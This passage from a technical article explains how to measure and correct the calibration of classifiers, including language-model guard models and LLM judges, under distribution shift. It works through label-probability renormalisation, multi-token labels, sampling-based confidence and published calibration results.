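| EMQ after source recalibration | 5.48 | 1.0 | 35.1 |
| DMCal | 5.77 | 2.1 | 35.0 |

The last column shows how badly these corrections can fail. Counting the naive Bayes classifier's predicted classes gave class frequencies that were wrong by 51 percentage points on average, about the same error as predicting one class for every input. Such predictions contain almost no information about the class frequencies, so the correction amplifies noise. An evaluator can detect this on source data by checking whether the classifier predicts the positive class about equally often for positive and negative cases.

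TransCal gave the best estimates of class frequencies under covariate shift but some of the worst estimates of accuracy. Its probabilities were right on average, apparently because the errors for predicted positives and predicted negatives cancelled out. DoC did fairly well on most tasks under both kinds of shift. Moreo notes that DoC may have had an advantage, because its training samples were generated differently for each kind of shift.

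Among methods for estimating class frequencies, those that did best under one kind of shift were often among the worst under the other, so the evaluator has to know which kind is present. A few well-chosen target labels can help identify it. In the example with 90% and 10%, assuming covariate shift leaves a prediction of 0.6 for the common class unchanged, while correcting for label shift raises it to 0.931. Among 20 labelled target inputs with that prediction, about 12 would belong to the common class under covariate shift and about 19 under label shift.

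## Language models used as classifiers

People now use language models to moderate, grade and sort text. Such a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and has no fixed list of K classes, so an evaluator has to turn its output into probabilities for the allowed labels before computing log-loss or predictive entropy. The evaluator can renormalise the probabilities of the label tokens, count labels over repeated samples, or prompt the model to state its confidence. These methods can give very different probabilities for the same model and input.

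### Probability outside the label set

The most direct method takes the probability q(k | x) of each label's token and divides it by the total for all labels:

p(k | x) = q(k | x) / Σⱼ q(j | x)

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula for guard models, which check prompts and responses for unsafe content.

Suppose a guard model assigns a probability of 0.56 to "unsafe" and 0.14 to "safe". The remaining 0.30 goes to tokens outside the label set, such as "The" or a line break. In the table, those tokens count as a single third outcome before renormalising.

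| | Before renormalising | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "unsafe" | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| Probability of "safe" | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.387 | 0.722 |
| Log-loss if the text is unsafe (bits) | 0.837 | 0.322 |
| Log-loss if the text is safe (bits) | 2.837 | 2.322 |
| Average log-loss if 80% of such texts are unsafe (bits) | 1.237 | 0.722 |

Renormalising lowers the log-loss by −log₂ 0.7 = 0.515 bits, whichever label is true, and the entropy by 0.665 bits, so the loss-entropy gap (log-loss minus entropy) rises from −0.15 bits to zero. Comparing two models is fair only if both sets of probabilities were processed in the same way.

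The tokens outside the label set may carry information about the label. If 0.20 of the 0.30 is on "Safe" with a capital letter, it should be added to the probability of "safe". The renormalised probabilities are then 0.62 and 0.38, and the entropy is 0.957 bits. Renormalising also hides how little probability the labels had. Token probabilities of 0.008 and 0.002 also become 0.8 and 0.2, although the model was about to write something else. The average probability outside the label set is therefore worth reporting, as is whether it is larger on the target.

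Commercial services often make this method difficult because, as *CorrectGuard* (2026) notes, standard interfaces generally don't give probabilities for arbitrary candidate answers. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies moral values in text, looks for the opposite label among the 20 most likely tokens. If the opposite label isn't there, *MoVa* gives the predicted label a probability of 1, so a single error on such an input makes the log-loss infinite. It is safer to give the missing label the probability of the 20th token, which is the most it could have had.

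### Labels with several tokens

If a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each given the tokens before it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how this can put longer labels such as "very positive" at a disadvantage. Many people therefore use a heuristic, averaging the log probabilities over a label's tokens instead of adding them. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) points out that only the sum gives the model's actual distribution over the allowed labels.

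A third method arranges the labels in a tree, in which labels that begin with the same tokens share a branch, and renormalises the probabilities at every fork. Suppose the labels are "positive", "very positive" and "very negative". "Positive" and "very" each have probability 0.4 as the first token. After "very", the next token is "positive" with probability 0.5 and "negative" with probability 0.1.

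| Method | Positive | Very positive | Very negative | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log probabilities | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.063 | 1.20 |
| Renormalising at each fork | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.083 | 1.33 |
| Average log probability | 0.382 | 0.427 | 0.191 | 1.51 |

Averaging even changes the predicted class. If the true label is "very positive", the loss is 1.68 bits with the first method, 1.26 with the second and 1.23 with the third. A report of log-loss or entropy should state the method used.

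### Repeated samples and stated confidence

Label frequencies over repeated samples can estimate a model's label probabilities without access to token probabilities, but the estimates are coarse. A label with a probability of 0.1 has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten samples, and if it is the true label, the log-loss is then infinite. Adding one to every label's count before computing the frequencies avoids this. Sampling at a temperature below 1 also makes the frequencies overstate the model's certainty. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two single-token labels become 0.94 and 0.06.

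Sampling is more useful when a model writes out its reasoning before the label. Suppose half of its answers reason towards "safe" and half towards "unsafe", and each then gives its label a probability of 0.99. The label distribution within any one answer has an entropy of 0.081 bits, but the label distribution averaged over all answers has an entropy of 1 bit.

A stated confidence is a single number for the chosen label. The evaluator has to clip any stated 100% and, with more than two classes, decide how to divide the remaining probability among the other classes.

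*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared the methods on five English datasets with 3 to 151 labels. The table gives averages over nine open models. AUC here is the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one. The Brier score uses only the confidence in the predicted label and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
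|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Stated percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Stated on a five-step verbal scale, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Sum of log probabilities | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Average log probability, forks only | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.211 |
| Single letters in place of labels | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |

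The verbal scale gave the lowest calibration error, but token probabilities were much better at separating correct predictions from wrong ones, so they are the better starting point if labels are available for recalibration. Sampling ten answers gave an ECE of 0.254, close to the 0.276 that complete confidence in every prediction would give, so the samples probably agreed almost every time. Cook and Song didn't measure log-loss or test the methods under distribution shift.

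### What counts as source and what counts as shift

The source distribution is hard to identify for a language model because there may be no labelled training data for the task. The pretraining text contains examples of many tasks in unknown proportions, and developers seldom publish all the data they used after pretraining. Cook and Song could not rule out that the models had been trained on their test datasets. Without a known source density, nobody can compute true importance weights. A practical substitute is to treat the labelled examples used to choose the prompt, threshold or temperature as the source.

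*UniGuard* (2026) distinguishes several changes that can affect a guard model: new input formats, new policies, new combinations of familiar features, and new content. New topics are covariate shift if the labelling rules stay the same. A new policy, such as a company's ban on advice about drug doses, is concept shift, and entropy cannot reveal it if nobody updates the prompt. A new language mainly changes the inputs, but annotators may also judge an expression differently in another language.

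Changing the prompt changes the classifier but not the target. Log-loss measured with the old prompt therefore applies to a different classifier, even if the new wording means the same thing. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a study of language models as judges, reports that the share of unusable replies varied between 2% and 11% when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning. A vendor's update to the model also creates a new classifier.

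### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar data

Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. The models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, 14.4%, but its ECE ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% between datasets. When it classified responses to jailbreak attempts, its ECE ranged from 9.2% for responses written by Qwen to 37.3% for those written by Koala.

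Overconfidence can't fully explain the guard models' calibration error, although the study describes them as overconfident. On prompts with jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%. That F1 score implies an error rate of at most 13.4%, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate. Most of this ECE must therefore come from underconfidence, unless the ECE and F1 score were computed from different predictions.

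The same study tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It divides each label's probability by the one the model gives that label for a blank input, then renormalises. For a single space, WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%, so the correction multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by 199 and turned a 1% probability of "unsafe" into 67%. The correction is the same however common unsafe content is in the target data. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on a set of harmful requests but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. For the other five guard models tested on prompts, average ECE fell slightly.

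Newer guard models still have this weakness. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested guards on benchmarks held out from the training of their own model, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard was best at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but it and WildGuard placed lower on log-loss and Brier score than on classification. The average ECE was 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard.

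LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them given the label "unsafe" and the label "safe", rather than predicting a label token. If s is the log-likelihood under "unsafe" minus the log-likelihood under "safe", in nats, the probability of "unsafe" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). This formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 1% of messages are unsafe, a text to which the formula gives a probability of 0.9 should get 0.083, even if both likelihoods are exactly right. The low ECE on benchmarks with many unsafe texts may therefore not carry over to ordinary traffic.

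*CorrectGuard* trains separate models to estimate whether a guard's verdict is right. On held-out datasets, the best combination had an ECE of 0.206. The estimates were still good at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones, so they could help choose which cases a person should review.

### Judges on new tasks

Afrin and Shihab had 13 language models judge whether answers were correct and state a probability, in eight domains including mathematics, code and summaries. They fitted recalibration methods on one domain and tested them on another, in 1,176 combinations of judge, source domain, target domain and answer-writing model.

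The eight judges in the main comparison had an average Brier score of 0.414 before recalibration. A judge that always gave a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25 on this version of the measure. The table shows how recalibration changed the scores. Log-loss appears to be in nats, and "Made worse" is the share of transfers in which the Brier score rose.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in log-loss | Made worse |
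|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling on the source | −0.147 | −3.87 | 13% |
| Platt scaling on the source | −0.052 | −2.56 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling on all other domains | −0.163 | −3.92 | 17% |
| Label-shift correction | +0.023 | −0.90 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling on 16 target labels | −0.171 | −3.90 | 9% |
| Platt scaling on 16 target labels | −0.136 | −2.32 | 12% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise that temperature scaling with 16 target labels caused harm much less often than Platt scaling fitted on source data. Much of that advantage comes from the scaling method rather than the target labels, because temperature scaling fitted on source data was nearly as good. Even the best result leaves an average Brier score of 0.243, hardly better than always predicting 0.5, so the recalibration mostly removed unjustified extreme probabilities from the judges' outputs.

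Target labels made more difference for stronger judges. Four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average Brier score of 0.299 before recalibration. Platt scaling raised it by 0.018 when fitted on source labels and lowered it by 0.118 when fitted on 16 target labels. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score rose by 0.052 with source labels and fell by 0.052 with target labels. The Sonnet result covers only one judge, and each domain had just 40 items.

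Importance weighting changed almost nothing. A classifier could typically separate source questions from target questions perfectly, so the two hardly overlapped in the word features it used. After capping, the weights were nearly equal, which gave a misleadingly high effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24.

Distribution shift can also make a model underestimate the probability of success. *RoboJev* (2026) presents a model that judges from images whether a robot has completed its task. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.032 on a familiar type of robot and 0.148 in unseen domains, where its probabilities of success were often too low.

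### What post-training does to the probabilities

Pretraining minimises log-loss on text, which rewards accurate probabilities for the next token. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and give preferred answers, and it often rewards only the answer, not the accuracy of the probability assigned to it. Suppose "unsafe" is the correct label for 80% of texts of some kind, and the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. If it answers "unsafe" with probability q, the expected reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, whereas expected log-loss is lowest at q = 0.8.

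Cook and Song cite a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that instruction tuning made token probabilities less calibrated than the original model's. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), Cao, Valiant and Liang compared Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the entropy of the text the models generated and raised their log-loss on human text. These results are consistent with the argument about rewards, but these models are also old, and the test involved writing rather than classification.

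Recent post-trained models differ widely in calibration. In Cook and Song's tests, Gemma 4 31B had an accuracy of 0.802 and an ECE of 0.190 with one of the token methods. If the error was all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 99%. Qwen 3.5 9B was less accurate, at 0.751, but had an ECE of only 0.053. That ECE is probably optimistic, because it was the best result from many combinations of model and method on the same data. Jev 1.13.0, a commercial classifier whose developer describes its training as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, had an accuracy of 0.788 and an ECE of 0.086. The tests can't isolate the effect of post-training, because they don't include the same models before it. But they do show that we can't assume a post-trained model's probabilities are useless, or that a more accurate model has better ones.

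### Entropy calibration of text generators

A language model that writes long texts can have a different kind of mismatch between entropy and log-loss. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared

- the entropy of the model's own texts, which is the average of −log₂ p(text) over texts that the model generates, and
- its log-loss on human text, which is the average of −log₂ p(text) over texts that people wrote.

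A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. GPT-2 had a log-loss of 4.57 bits per token on human text, but the entropy of its own long texts was 5.94 bits per token. (The paper gives these values as perplexities of 23.7 and 61.2, which are 2 to the power of the bits.)

The entropy rises because the model continues from its own mistakes. Suppose a model has an entropy and a log-loss of about 4 bits per token on human text. At each step, it has a 1% chance of writing a token that never occurs in human text, and after that its entropy stays at 8 bits per token. After 100 steps, 63% of its texts contain such a token, and the average entropy is 6.5 bits. Its log-loss on human text hardly changes, because giving 1% of the probability to such tokens adds only 0.0145 bits per token.

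A classifier's loss-entropy gap compares its average log-loss with its average predictive entropy on the same inputs from the target distribution. The equivalent for a text generator would compare its next-token entropy with its log-loss after the same human-written words. In the example, that gap is close to zero even though the model is badly entropy miscalibrated. Entropy calibration therefore shows little about a model that reads a message and outputs one label. It could matter more when the model first writes a long chain of reasoning, because the label then depends on text the model generated.

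Cao and colleagues tested whether entropy calibration error shrinks as models grow, using models with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The fitted trend implies that making a model ten times larger reduces the error by only about 11% for Wikipedia articles and stories, but by about half for code. Sampling at a lower temperature lowers entropy but raises log-loss on human text. Instruction tuning has a similar effect, and in the largest models it pushed entropy below log-loss.

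In theory, one can close this gap between entropy and log-loss without raising log-loss. Braverman and colleagues raise the probability of every complete text to the same power and renormalise, which is temperature scaling applied to whole texts. As with an ordinary temperature, the power with the lowest log-loss also makes entropy equal to log-loss. But renormalising requires a sum over all possible texts, which is impractical. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could instead adjust each token by the entropy expected after it, if another model can predict this entropy accurately, but they consider this procedure impractical too.

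### When context is missing

van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tested whether a language model becomes less certain when it has less information. The model, gpt-4o-mini, answered questions about 400 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Van Buuren cut each passage to its first 50%, 30% or 10%, or removed it completely, and drew ten short answers per question. Confidence was the share of the most common answer, and entropy measured how widely the ten answers were spread.

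With half the passage left, a curve fitted to entropy explained 24.3% of the variation in accuracy between questions, compared with 18.6% for confidence. Entropy was also the better predictor with 30% and 10% left. In a subset of questions that depended strongly on the passage, accuracy fell to 5% without it, but average confidence was still 52%.

Entropy can do better because it also reflects how the less common answers are spread. This advantage disappears when there are only two possible labels, as in most moderation, because both measures then rank the inputs in the same order.

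The study used one small model, one dataset and one way of removing context. Entropy explained about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Without the passage, the model gave the same wrong answer almost every time on 41 of the 400 questions. For example, when asked what "AFC" stands for, it answered with the Asian Football Confederation in nearly every sample, although the missing passage was about American football. Its entropy was close to zero on these questions, so neither measure could have revealed the errors. Differently worded versions of the same answer also count as different answers, which would inflate entropy for models that write longer replies.
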